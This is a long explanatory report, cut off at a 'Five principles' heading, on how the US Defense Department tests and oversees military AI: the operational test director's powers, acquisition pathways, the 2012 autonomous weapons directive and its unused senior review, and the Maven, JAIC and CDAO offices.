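# How the US Defense Department has governed the testing and assurance of military AI

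## Who tests American weapons, and which rules bind them

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) tests weapons before it buys them in large numbers. The laws and internal rules for that testing grew up around hardware: rifles, armored vehicles, aircraft, missiles. Since 2012 the department has written further rules for weapons that select their own targets, and later for artificial intelligence (AI) in general. These include ethical principles, reviews by senior officials, test manuals, and guidance on assurance, meaning the work of building justified confidence, from evidence, that a system will do what its users need and not do what it must not. The newer rules sit on top of the older ones. A targeting algorithm goes through the same purchasing system as a howitzer, and mostly the same testers, so a good deal of what happens to military AI follows from arrangements that nobody designed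 for it. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, a name that some recent documents carry.)

### Two kinds of test

The contractor and the government run developmental tests during design to find faults and to check the system against its specifications, for instance whether a radar detects an object of a given size at a given range. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". A system that meets every specification can still prove unsuitable, for example because it breaks too often or an ordinary mechanic cannot fix it.

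Several restrictions protect operational tests from people who would benefit from a favorable result. Under section 4171, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, employees of the company that built a major system may take part only in the roles they would have in combat, such as maintenance. A company that worked on the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. A study based only on computer models or design documents does not count as the required test. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Operational Testing*, the articles tested must at least contain the same parts and software as the first production batches, which rules out a hand-tuned prototype.

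Testers also conduct live-fire tests, which matter less for AI. They shoot real munitions at a vehicle loaded for combat, or fire a new munition at realistic targets.

Each military department has its own test organizations. The Army Test and Evaluation Command does both developmental and operational testing, while the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center do operational testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes this division. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The operational testers are separate from the offices that develop the weapons, but they belong to the same services that want them. They also depend on weapons programs to fund much of their work. By law, each system's budget covers its required operational test, and Air Force and Navy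 officials told GAO that testers also rely on programs for money to invest in digital tools.

### The operational test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the services' testers. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recalled that the Senate vote was 91–5 and that two scandals prompted it. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun for Army divisions, had failed tests. GAO reported in 1983 that unrealistic conditions cast serious doubt on the services' joint evaluations. It suggested that part of the problem was placing the test program under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, who was also responsible for developing weapons.

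Three years later, Congress expanded the office's role to include live-fire testing after unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley infantry vehicle, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight recounts in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

The president appoints the director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The president may remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and the director may advise on developmental testing but not take charge of it. In 1993 Congress struck the requirement that the director report "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally", though people often still describe the office as reporting straight to the Secretary. In 1994 Congress gave the director the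 right to communicate views to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval.

The office does not normally run tests itself. Its power lies at three points in the process:

- Before a test, the director must approve the plan in writing, including the funding. Without that approval, operational testing of a major program may not begin. The director also decides how many articles the program must buy for the test.
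- During preparation and testing, the director may send observers, and has a right to all the records and data in the department that the director considers necessary.
- Afterwards, the director writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat.

That last report goes to the Secretary and to the defense committees of Congress "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content". The Secretary may attach comments but may not edit the report. The department may not make a final decision to take a major program beyond low-rate initial production until the committees have received it. Low-rate initial production yields the small early batches that traditionally supply the units for testing.

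The department may put a weapon into full production even if the director reports that it is neither effective nor suitable, as long as the committees have received the report. The office can delay a decision and make it embarrassing, but it cannot veto it. If the department sends a system into operation before the full-production decision, the director's report is due "as soon as practicable" afterwards, so troops can lawfully receive a weapon before the director has formally judged it.

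The director must also send Congress an annual report by January 31, with an unclassified version if the main one is restricted. The report must assess the year's waivers (formal decisions to let a program skip a requirement) and deviations from testing requirements. The latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is dated March 2026. By the end of August, the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to have these reports, but the statute only requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version and does not mention a website.

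The oversight list determines which programs get this attention. Major defense acquisition programs are on it by law, mostly because of their cost, and the director may add others. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Instruction 5000.98, allows this for a program that might come to exceed the cost threshold, interest Congress or the department's leaders, or provide a critical combat capability. Once the director designates a program, it also needs an approved test plan. This discretion matters a great deal for AI, because software can be cheap by Pentagon standards and still select a weapon's targets. The director can also shorten the list, which fell from 265 programs to 173 in 2025, the year the Secretary cut most of the office's staff.

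### How the purchasing route decides the tests

In January 2020 the department reorganized its purchasing rules into six routes. Four of them matter for weapons, and the route a program takes determines which tests it must pass.

The major capability route is the traditional one for systems such as ships and aircraft. Statute and department policy both require a full initial operational test before full-rate production. The route is slow. GAO reported in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. This delay is the best argument for the faster routes, though GAO does not blame it mainly on testers. Its auditors have found that programs begin with unrealistic plans, and that tests expose them late, when the damage to cost and schedule is already large.

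The middle tier of acquisition is the most important of these. Congress created it in the fiscal 2016 defense policy act to deliver equipment within two to five years of a program's start, and made it a permanent part of Title 10 in the fiscal 2025 act, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*. The later act also lets a program that has successfully fielded equipment keep producing new versions without starting again as a new program.

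Middle-tier programs are not major programs in law, so the statutory requirement for an initial operational test does not automatically apply to them. Instruction 5000.98 calls instead for an "operational demonstration". If the product will move on to another acquisition route, the demonstration gives only a preliminary judgment. If it will go straight into service, testers are to run the demonstration as though it were an initial operational test. On paper, that closes most of the gap left by the statute. But the operational test office approves the strategy and plans only for programs on its list, which in February 2026 included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO figures cited by Senator Warren's office. GAO also reported a concern that the services might be using the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The figures cannot show the services'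 motive, because a service that needed speed would choose the same route.

The department has a separate route for urgently needed equipment that it can field in less than two years. The test strategy must support the decision to deploy, but it also includes a schedule for assessing the system once it is in use.

The software route dates from the same overhaul. A program must deliver a first usable version within a year of committing its funds, and then new capabilities at least once a year. Instruction 5000.98 requires an initial operational test to support fielding, and forbids programs from substituting the lighter "operational assessment". But another passage in the instruction lets the service test agency choose between the two for a given release, based on how critical the new capability is. The operational test office must approve that choice for programs on its list. Service testers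 should also work within the developer's process and watch its automated tests, "as resources allow".

Section 218 of the defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 orders the Secretary to set up an alternative test pathway. Programs on it are exempt from the master test plan and from the initial operational test in section 4171. The director may not require a particular test plan from them or approve their tests in advance. For any of these programs on the oversight list, the director gets unrestricted access to raw test data and must evaluate it independently throughout the program's life. Supporters of iterative development have wanted something like this for years, and for software that changes monthly, continuous data may well be more useful than one large test. But the director can no longer delay these programs' tests until the plans are good enough.

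The scope of the exemption is debatable. Commentators at War on the Rocks read section 218 as giving some software and fast-moving programs access to the pathway without guaranteeing it. But the definition of a covered program includes any program "relating to software and covered hardware" that starts on or after December 18, 2025, as well as those the Secretary designates. On a plain reading, much new military AI would qualify without being designated. Congress gave the Secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to issue guidance for implementing the pathway.

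### Law, policy and advice

The documents that govern testing look alike, and officials cite them in the same breath, but they differ greatly in force.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress; officials only where the text allows a waiver |
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Those two, or an official the directive names |
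| Instruction | Usually an under secretary or an official of similar standing | The issuer, a superior, or an official the instruction names |
| Manual | Usually an official of the same standing, to carry out a directive or instruction | As for an instruction |
| Memorandum | Any official, for the people under that official's authority | The signer, a successor or a superior |
| Guidebook | A staff office | Nobody needs to; programs may ignore it |

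The live-fire section of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary waive live-fire testing if it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but the Secretary must certify this to Congress and explain how the department will evaluate the system instead. In time of war or mobilization, the president may suspend the whole section. Section 4171 contains no comparable waiver for the initial operational test. Before section 218, exempting a major weapon program from that test required a new law.

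The department writes all the rules below statute. Directives set policy and assign responsibilities, while instructions and manuals set out the procedures. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that an under secretary approved, cites one directive and one instruction as its authority. These rules bind program managers, but more senior officials can waive them, often without telling anyone outside the department. Under Instruction 5000.98, for example, a test that loses required data is incomplete "unless the DOT&E [the test director] waives the requirement." Congress might learn of the waiver months later from the annual report.

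The autonomous weapons directive, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is one of these internal rules. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons, but the department can revoke that requirement itself.

Memorandums have no fixed place in the ranking because their force depends on who signs them. One from a mid-level office may carry little weight. One from the Secretary can override an instruction that took years to negotiate, since the Secretary outranks everyone who signs instructions, but it cannot override a statute. The Secretary's memorandum of May 2025 shrank the operational test office and ordered it to eliminate its "non-statutory or redundant functions", in the wording of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Duties that Congress had written into law survived, at least formally, while those based on policy or habit could be cut. GAO therefore raised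 the question of whether explicit requirements are needed to secure oversight of middle-tier and classified programs.

Guidebooks are the least binding documents, and they make up much of what the department has published on testing AI. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, offers "focused guidance and recommended practices". GAO's auditors excluded such documents from their 2025 review of test policy because they considered guidance generally optional.

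### Why learned software strains the system

All of this works best when the system under test stays the same, as a rifle does. It works less well for software that learns from data. Developers fit a model to examples instead of writing out its behavior rule by rule, so nobody can tell from the code what it will do with an input unlike those examples. An image classifier that recognizes tanks in summer fields may do badly in snow, or against an enemy that drapes its tanks in netting, even though its test result was accurate for the earlier conditions. When the developers retrain the model to fix the problem, they create a new model, and the old test result may no longer apply to it.

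Instruction 5000.98 reflects this. Program managers are to agree with the testers on triggers, such as the passage of time or a change of mission, for checking whether performance has drifted, and AI-enabled systems are to have more frequent follow-on tests. These demands are sensible, but they turn testing from one large event near the end of a program into permanent work that needs staff. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, a paper on the website of Douglas Schmidt, the former director who signed the instruction, states that the department can field software-enabled capabilities faster than anyone can objectively assess them.

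### Four questions to put to any check

Since 2012 the Pentagon has produced a large number of boards, principles, toolkits and manuals for AI. Their titles reveal little about whether they constrain anybody. Four questions do better:

1. Is the checker independent of the people whose work is under review?
2. Does the checker see the evidence?
3. Can the checker stop or change a fielding?
4. Is there a recorded case in which that happened?

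The fourth question is the hardest to answer fairly. A program manager who expects a harsh report may fix the fault beforehand, so the check works but leaves no trace. Classified programs also leave few public traces. The absence of a recorded case therefore does not prove that a check is ineffective, but there is even less reason to assume that a rule works just because it exists.

The operational test office is a useful first case because, on the first two questions, its legal position is about as strong as any internal checker in the department could hope for. On the third, it can delay programs and expose problems. On the fourth, its early record was poor. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the office's oversight of six weapon systems and found that it had some effect on how the services tested but minimal effect on major production decisions. The full text, GAO's *Quality of DOD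 Operational Testing and Reporting*, found, more worryingly, that test results tended to look better than the weapons were likely to perform in combat. The director then still reported personally to the Secretary, and the law already barred full production without a report.

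## The first directive on autonomous weapons and its unused review, 2012 to 2019

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the autonomous weapons directive on November 21, 2012. No other country had published such a detailed policy on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), which is otherwise critical of the directive. The directive added a senior review for weapons that would choose their own targets in new ways. Three of the department's top officials had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. More than six years later, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review.

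### What the directive was meant to prevent

The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The glossary lists possible causes of such failures, including coding errors, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations.

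Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the working group that drafted the directive. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published after he left the Pentagon, he measured the danger by how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it. If a person has to authorize each shot, a faulty weapon stops after every engagement, and the operator has a chance to notice the fault. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type might fail at the same time.

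Something close to this had already happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Army's Patriot air defense missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to keep Patriot crews vigilant. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) puts much of the blame on the Army's trust in an automatic mode that fires unless the crew intervenes. The mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and it worked poorly in the crowded, ambiguous airspace lower down.

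Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, which the crew had permission to engage in self-defense. In response, commanders kept launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck the F-18.

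Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War had produced some of the same kinds of incident, but the Army acted on neither. It added more oversight of firing decisions and put similar incidents into its training only after the losses, and Hawley still considered the training too short. This is a discouraging precedent for a policy that relies heavily on testing, because the Army kept using the weapon in the same way after tests had revealed the problem.

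There is no clear public evidence that these losses prompted the directive, which mentions no past accident. Scharre, who helped write the directive, also wrote the preface to Hawley's report. He called the lessons of Patriot "vital" for understanding people and automation in lethal systems, but he did not say that they had led to the directive.

### Which weapons it covered

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". An autonomous weapon is called human-supervised (operator-supervised since 2023) if an operator can halt the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected. It may do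 nearly everything else itself, including finding, identifying and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2022 that the definitions never mention machine learning. His example in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that qualifies as an autonomous weapon even though its software is conventional. It circles for up to nine hours, waits for an enemy radar to switch on, and attacks it.

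| Kind of system | Example | Treatment in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen target | Covered, normally without senior review |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attack | Aegis and Phalanx on Navy ships; Patriot in automatic mode | Covered, without senior review unless it selects people as targets |
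| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Radar jammer | Covered, without senior review |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Drone that hunts for tanks and attacks them by itself | Covered, with two senior reviews |
| Cyber systems, mines, unarmed drones, unguided or hand-guided munitions | Software that attacks a computer network | Outside the directive |

In his book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the three covered classes that did not need senior review had a "green light" because militaries already used them widely. A new use of autonomy got a "yellow light".

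Patriot did not need the review, although its accidents best illustrate the danger. Human Rights Watch allowed that an exception for defensive systems may be legitimate, and there is a fair case for one because a person cannot react fast enough to a salvo of missiles and a crew on the spot can shut the system down. But Patriot also had crews on the spot during its 2003 accidents. The rule against selecting people as targets does not help much either, since it evidently treats a piloted aircraft as an object, and Aegis can shoot one down in its automatic mode.

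Cyber weapons had a broader exemption. A missile defense system that skipped the senior review still had to meet the directive's testing and design requirements, but a cyber weapon did not. The directive gives no reason. Allen defended the treatment of both by arguing that dozens of militaries already used and broadly accepted such weapons. That explains why the department would not ban cyber weapons, but not why it would exempt them from the testing rules.

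### Human judgment and testing

Every weapon the directive covered had to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) quotes an August 2018 paper in which the US government wrote that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The service added that human judgment requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require them to control it manually.

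This can allow a weapon a great deal of freedom. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive, gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses a computer vision algorithm to search for its own target. Nobody can recall it after launch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that the commander who authorized the attack and the operator who launched the missile have supplied the human judgment.

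The loose wording helps one rule cover systems as different as radar jammers and cruise missiles. But it gives testers nothing to measure, and Human Rights Watch objected that it was unclear who would decide what was appropriate. The three senior reviewers could have settled the meaning case by case, but they had no cases to review. Hawley had seen a similar phrase, "positive human control", have little effect on how the Army developed or used air and missile defense systems. Those systems had operated under that requirement for about 20 years, though nobody had clearly defined it. Officials would declare it met when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

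The directive required realistic developmental and operational tests against an adversary who adapts, and testers had to look for unexpected behavior in complex surroundings. A weapon had to complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls had to be easy for trained operators to understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

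After the initial operational test, any further change to the system required new tests. Testers had to check that an update had not degraded critical safety features, and had to identify and test any new state in which the software could operate. The director of the operational test office could order a new test of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service took these rules to cover changes that come from machine learning, which would have required new tests after a developer retrained a target-recognition model. The rules were farsighted for 2012, but the directive set no pass mark. Tests had to meet a "sufficient standard" given the harm a failure could do, and the operational test office had to evaluate only the systems on its oversight list.

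### The two-stage review

A military service that wanted an autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes had to submit it to the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. All three had to approve it, twice:

1. **Before formal development,** roughly the point at which a program starts to spend large sums, they had to make sure of five things. The design allowed for appropriate human judgment. The weapon would finish its engagements in the intended time, or stop or ask for input. The design minimized dangerous failures and loss of control. Plans existed for realistic tests. Lawyers had completed a preliminary review.
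2. **Before fielding,** they had to make sure of six. The weapon, its controls and its crews' training had demonstrated that people could exercise judgment and stay within the law of war. Safeguards were in place. Tests had assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Operators had adequate training and doctrine. They could understand the controls and switch functions off. Lawyers had completed a full review.

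On paper, the three officials who reviewed autonomous weapons had more power than the operational test office has. Any one of them could block a weapon, whereas the test director can only delay it and publicize its faults. But they were less independent, because one of them was also the department's chief weapons buyer.

The directive left unclear when and how a review should start. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 text, lists its practical problems in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), his line-by-line notes on the revised version. The purchasing process did not require anyone to consider whether a program needed the review; there was "no box to check". A service that wanted a review had no clear place to request one. The directive did not define "formal development" or "fielding", the two events that were supposed to trigger a review. The Congressional Research Service (2022)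 reported that, ten years after creating the review, the department was still developing a handbook to guide it.

The Deputy Secretary could waive everything except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need", which the directive did not define. The three reviewing officials had to request the waiver, and Scharre reads the 2012 wording as requiring all three to agree. The directive did not require the department to tell Congress or the public that it had granted a waiver.

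### Neither a ban nor a "human in the loop"

The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. If a weapon meets the criteria and the three officials approve, the department may build and field it. "It's not a red light," Scharre said of the policy in Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019). The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve each engagement. When the Breaking Defense reporter used it in a question to the Pentagon, spokesperson Elissa Smith advised him not to suggest that the department had set requirements in those terms.

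Many people, some of them in senior positions, have mistakenly believed that department policy requires a human to authorize every attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for shooting down drones, said that the policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal attacks on people. Allen, who collected both remarks, noted that Breaking Defense had described Murray's version as official policy, two years after its own reporter had received Smith's correction. *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019), an article carried by DSIAC, a Defense Department information service, said that humans would always make the final decision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) was still correcting news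 reports that US policy bans autonomous weapons.

This does not mean that the department lets machines start fights on their own authority. Horowitz told the interviewer Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons. Human responsibility for using them rests on the law of war and separate Pentagon policy, which also apply to weapons as simple as a bow and arrow.

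### The 2019 statement

Smith's correction came while the Army had a minor public relations problem. It had asked companies for ideas for ATLAS, a targeting system that would help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster", and headlines about killing machines followed. The Army added a paragraph to its solicitation promising compliance with the directive but did not change the program. Its defense was reasonable, since it insisted that a person would always make the decision to fire.

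The Breaking Defense reporter asked whether the waiver clause meant that secret programs might already include lethal AI. Smith replied that, to date, "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Three weeks later, on March 27, 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that "therefore" none had gone through the review.

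The two statements match but may not be independent, because the research service gave no separate evidence and its analysts depend on what the department tells them about classified work. By November 2022 the analysts had softened their wording, writing that the United States was "not currently known" to be developing such weapons and that none was "known" to have gone through the review. In 2023 officials would no longer discuss individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

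Frank Kendall, the acquisition chief under President Obama, was one of the three officials whose approval the directive required. He told Scharre for *Army of None* that no weapon had been autonomous enough to trigger the review: "We haven't had anything that was even remotely close to autonomously lethal." Kendall would almost certainly have known about any submission, so the evidence that the review went unused is fairly solid for the directive's first years. For 2017 to 2019, the evidence is mainly one sentence from Smith.

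### Why no weapon reached the review

The simplest explanation is that no program requiring the review had reached formal development, the stage at which it started. The most ambitious work was still research, which the directive did not regulate. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), for example, was trying to teach software to recognize military targets in radar images in its TRACE program. Existing algorithms produced too many false alarms. Bradford Tousley, who ran a neighboring DARPA office, told Scharre that his greatest worry about autonomous systems was whether anyone could test them well enough to trust them. Interviewed by Sauer (2021) in *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?*, Scharre was still "hard pressed" to name a development program anywhere that was clearly designed to produce a fully autonomous weapon.

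Breaking Defense also offered a cultural reason, which was that officers did not want such weapons. Its reporter wrote that everyone he had spoken to in at least eight years wanted AI to help people, not replace them. Most officers probably did think this way, but the Pentagon's second-ranking official was open to the sort of weapon the review was for. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary from 2014 to 2017, told Scharre that he was not worried by weapons that loiter over an area and pick their own targets, provided that commanders were relatively sure no friendly forces were there. "Let the weapon decide," he said. Immature technology is therefore a better explanation than distaste.

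Programs could also stay outside the review because of how the directive distinguished semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Work described firing a missile from 150 nautical miles away at an area where sensors had located a Russian battalion. Nobody would know in advance which vehicles it would hit, and the missile might select among tanks, artillery and infantry carriers by its own priorities. The missile was semi-autonomous and needed no senior review if the battalion was a "specific target group" that a person had selected. Otherwise, it was autonomous. The 2012 directive did not define the term, and Scharre later called it a source of "considerable confusion".

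The classification also depended on how a weapon was meant to be used. A missile that locks on to a target after launch counted as semi-autonomous if its crew's procedures made it as likely as possible that the seeker would see only the chosen targets. The same missile, fired with less care into a busier area, might behave like an autonomous weapon. Scharre told Sauer that many programs were heading toward greater autonomy and might "walk up to the line but perhaps not cross it". He named two missiles, the American LRASM and the British Brimstone, that added autonomous features without being autonomous weapons. The directive left a lot of room below the threshold for review, and a program's own sponsors made the first judgment about which side it was on, though none of this shows that anyone designed or labeled a weapon to escape review.

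Waivers are the least likely explanation. Breaking Defense raised the possibility in 2023, because a weapon with a waiver would not have been "required" to undergo review, and Smith's statement would still be literally true. But she was answering a question about waivers and secret programs. Only a weapon that met the criteria for review would have needed a waiver, and Kendall said there were no such weapons in his time. Waivers were also not easy to get, because a service had to persuade the same three officials who would otherwise have reviewed the weapon, and then the Deputy Secretary. No public evidence of a waiver has appeared, but outsiders cannot rule one out, because the department had no duty to disclose waivers and an urgent secret program would be the most likely to receive one.

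The last possibility is that the prospect of review put people off. Horowitz wrote that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and that fear of bureaucracy was holding back work that the technology would have allowed. Pelini's mistake is especially strong evidence because his job was defense against drones, and Allen notes that the policy expressly exempted some of the uses Pelini thought it ruled out. This testimony is better evidence than the absence of any attempt, which Allen took as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the process was. There would also have been no attempts if nobody had a suitable weapon, or if nobody knew where to send the forms.

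Horowitz and Allen disagree about how heavy the burden was. Allen calls the process "incredibly rigorous", with eleven requirements that each demanded considerable evidence. Horowitz, writing about the revised version, calls it a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet. If he is right, a false belief about the rules restrained the services, and the review itself did little. Both men wanted the department to explain its policy better, so they had some reason to stress the confusion. Allen's two examples of confused officers also date from 2021, and neither he nor Horowitz names a weapon that somebody abandoned because of the directive. However, if an engineer dropped an idea early because he expected three senior officials to refuse it, there would be no record of it.

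Immature technology and a high threshold are enough to explain why the review went unused, at least for the years Kendall could vouch for. Deterrence probably played some part, but how much is unknown. Even the department's classified files might not settle the question, because until 2023 the directive did not require programs to record why they thought a weapon fell outside the senior review. In many cases, the decision may never have been written down.

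## New AI offices and ethical principles, 2017 to 2024

While the senior review for autonomous weapons went unused, the Pentagon was using AI for tasks the directive did not cover, beginning with the analysis of drone video. Between 2017 and 2022 it created three successive organizations to spread the technology faster. Its AI ethics program developed within the second and third, so the officials charged with spreading AI also had to ensure that it was used responsibly.

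### Project Maven

By 2017, drones were sending back far more video than analysts could watch. On April 26, Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up a team known as Project Maven to help with the campaign against the Islamic State. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to field software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts to them. The team had to organize the labeling of training data, build or buy algorithms, find computing power, and work the results into existing programs in 90-day sprints. It first focused on 38 classes of objects, according to a Department of Defense news article.

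Maven started with six people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that forces fighting the Islamic State were soon using Maven's software, though most purchasing programs take years or decades to reach the battlefield. Initial funding was $70 million, according to *Project Maven*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki that is copied from Wikipedia and so is a weak source for a budget.

The Under Secretary for Intelligence oversaw the project, but it also reported directly to Work, who wanted monthly updates. Work put the project in charge of consolidating existing efforts within military intelligence that used AI, so its role there was more than advisory. He gave it no such authority over AI in the rest of the services.

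The plan for Maven included little about testing. Work set no test requirement, and the director of operational testing received a copy of the memorandum but no seat on the steering group. The intelligence office, the services, the Joint Staff and the department's lawyers had seats, and the intelligence under secretary could add members. Leaving testing out is easier to defend for software that points out objects to an analyst than for a weapon. But *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) described Maven's purpose as identifying potential military targets in masses of video, and mislabeling a vehicle in that setting could get people killed.

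### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea of a central AI organization to the first recommendations of the Defense Innovation Board, made in October 2016. The board is a panel of outsiders from business, universities and nonprofits that advises the department's leaders. On June 27, 2018, Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). According to the order, as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), the center was to deliver AI faster, spread its effects across the department, and synchronize the department's AI work. It reported to the department's chief information officer rather than directly to the Deputy Secretary, as Maven did.

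The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists the center's first large projects, which covered predicting when equipment would need maintenance, disaster relief, the health of troops, and business processes. These were mostly sensible places to learn, since a mistaken maintenance forecast does less harm than a mistaken target. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the center would also take over Maven, which had become controversial after thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation to Patrick) moved from running Maven to running the center, and in Senate testimony Shanahan (2019) called Maven the department's "pathfinder project" for AI. But in 2020 Klare still described Maven as a companion to the center, so the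 department had apparently kept the two separate.

In 2018, when the Pentagon had about 600 AI projects, the department told Congress that the center would cost about $1.7 billion over six years, Futurism reported. For fiscal 2021, the department requested $800 million for the center and Maven together.

Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the center would oversee almost all AI work in the services and defense agencies, apart from projects under $15 million. "Oversee" probably overstates the center's authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, Patrick Shanahan directed it to coordinate projects above that amount, which would let it learn about a project and comment on it. The Service's account mentions no power to cancel or hold back a project. The center could also offer the services shared data, tools and expertise,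 and it probably had to rely on that help to influence their work.

### One AI office

On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to create the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), or AI office. It absorbed the center and three other organizations listed in its own history: the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer, and Advana, a data analytics program from the Comptroller's office. The AI office was fully operating by June 1, 2022, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022), and the department closed the center that year. By law, the Chief Data Officer reports through the chief information officer, so Hicks could only align that post "operationally" with the new office.

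Hicks made the AI office report directly to the Deputy Secretary and later said she had wanted it to be "empowered". A February 2022 memorandum made the office the lead on the department's strategy and policy for data and AI. The office also had to remove barriers to adoption, build shared digital infrastructure, and expand solutions that had already worked.

The AI office had more authority than the center. It could write policy for the whole department, and its chief could take disputes straight to the Deputy Secretary, whom the services had to obey. The services still owned their programs, however. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, describes how the AI office issues central guidance on responsible use and the components (the services, agencies and other parts of the department) carry it out. Much of the office's influence therefore depended on its direct access to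 the Deputy Secretary, which it lost in August 2025 when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief.

### Five principles

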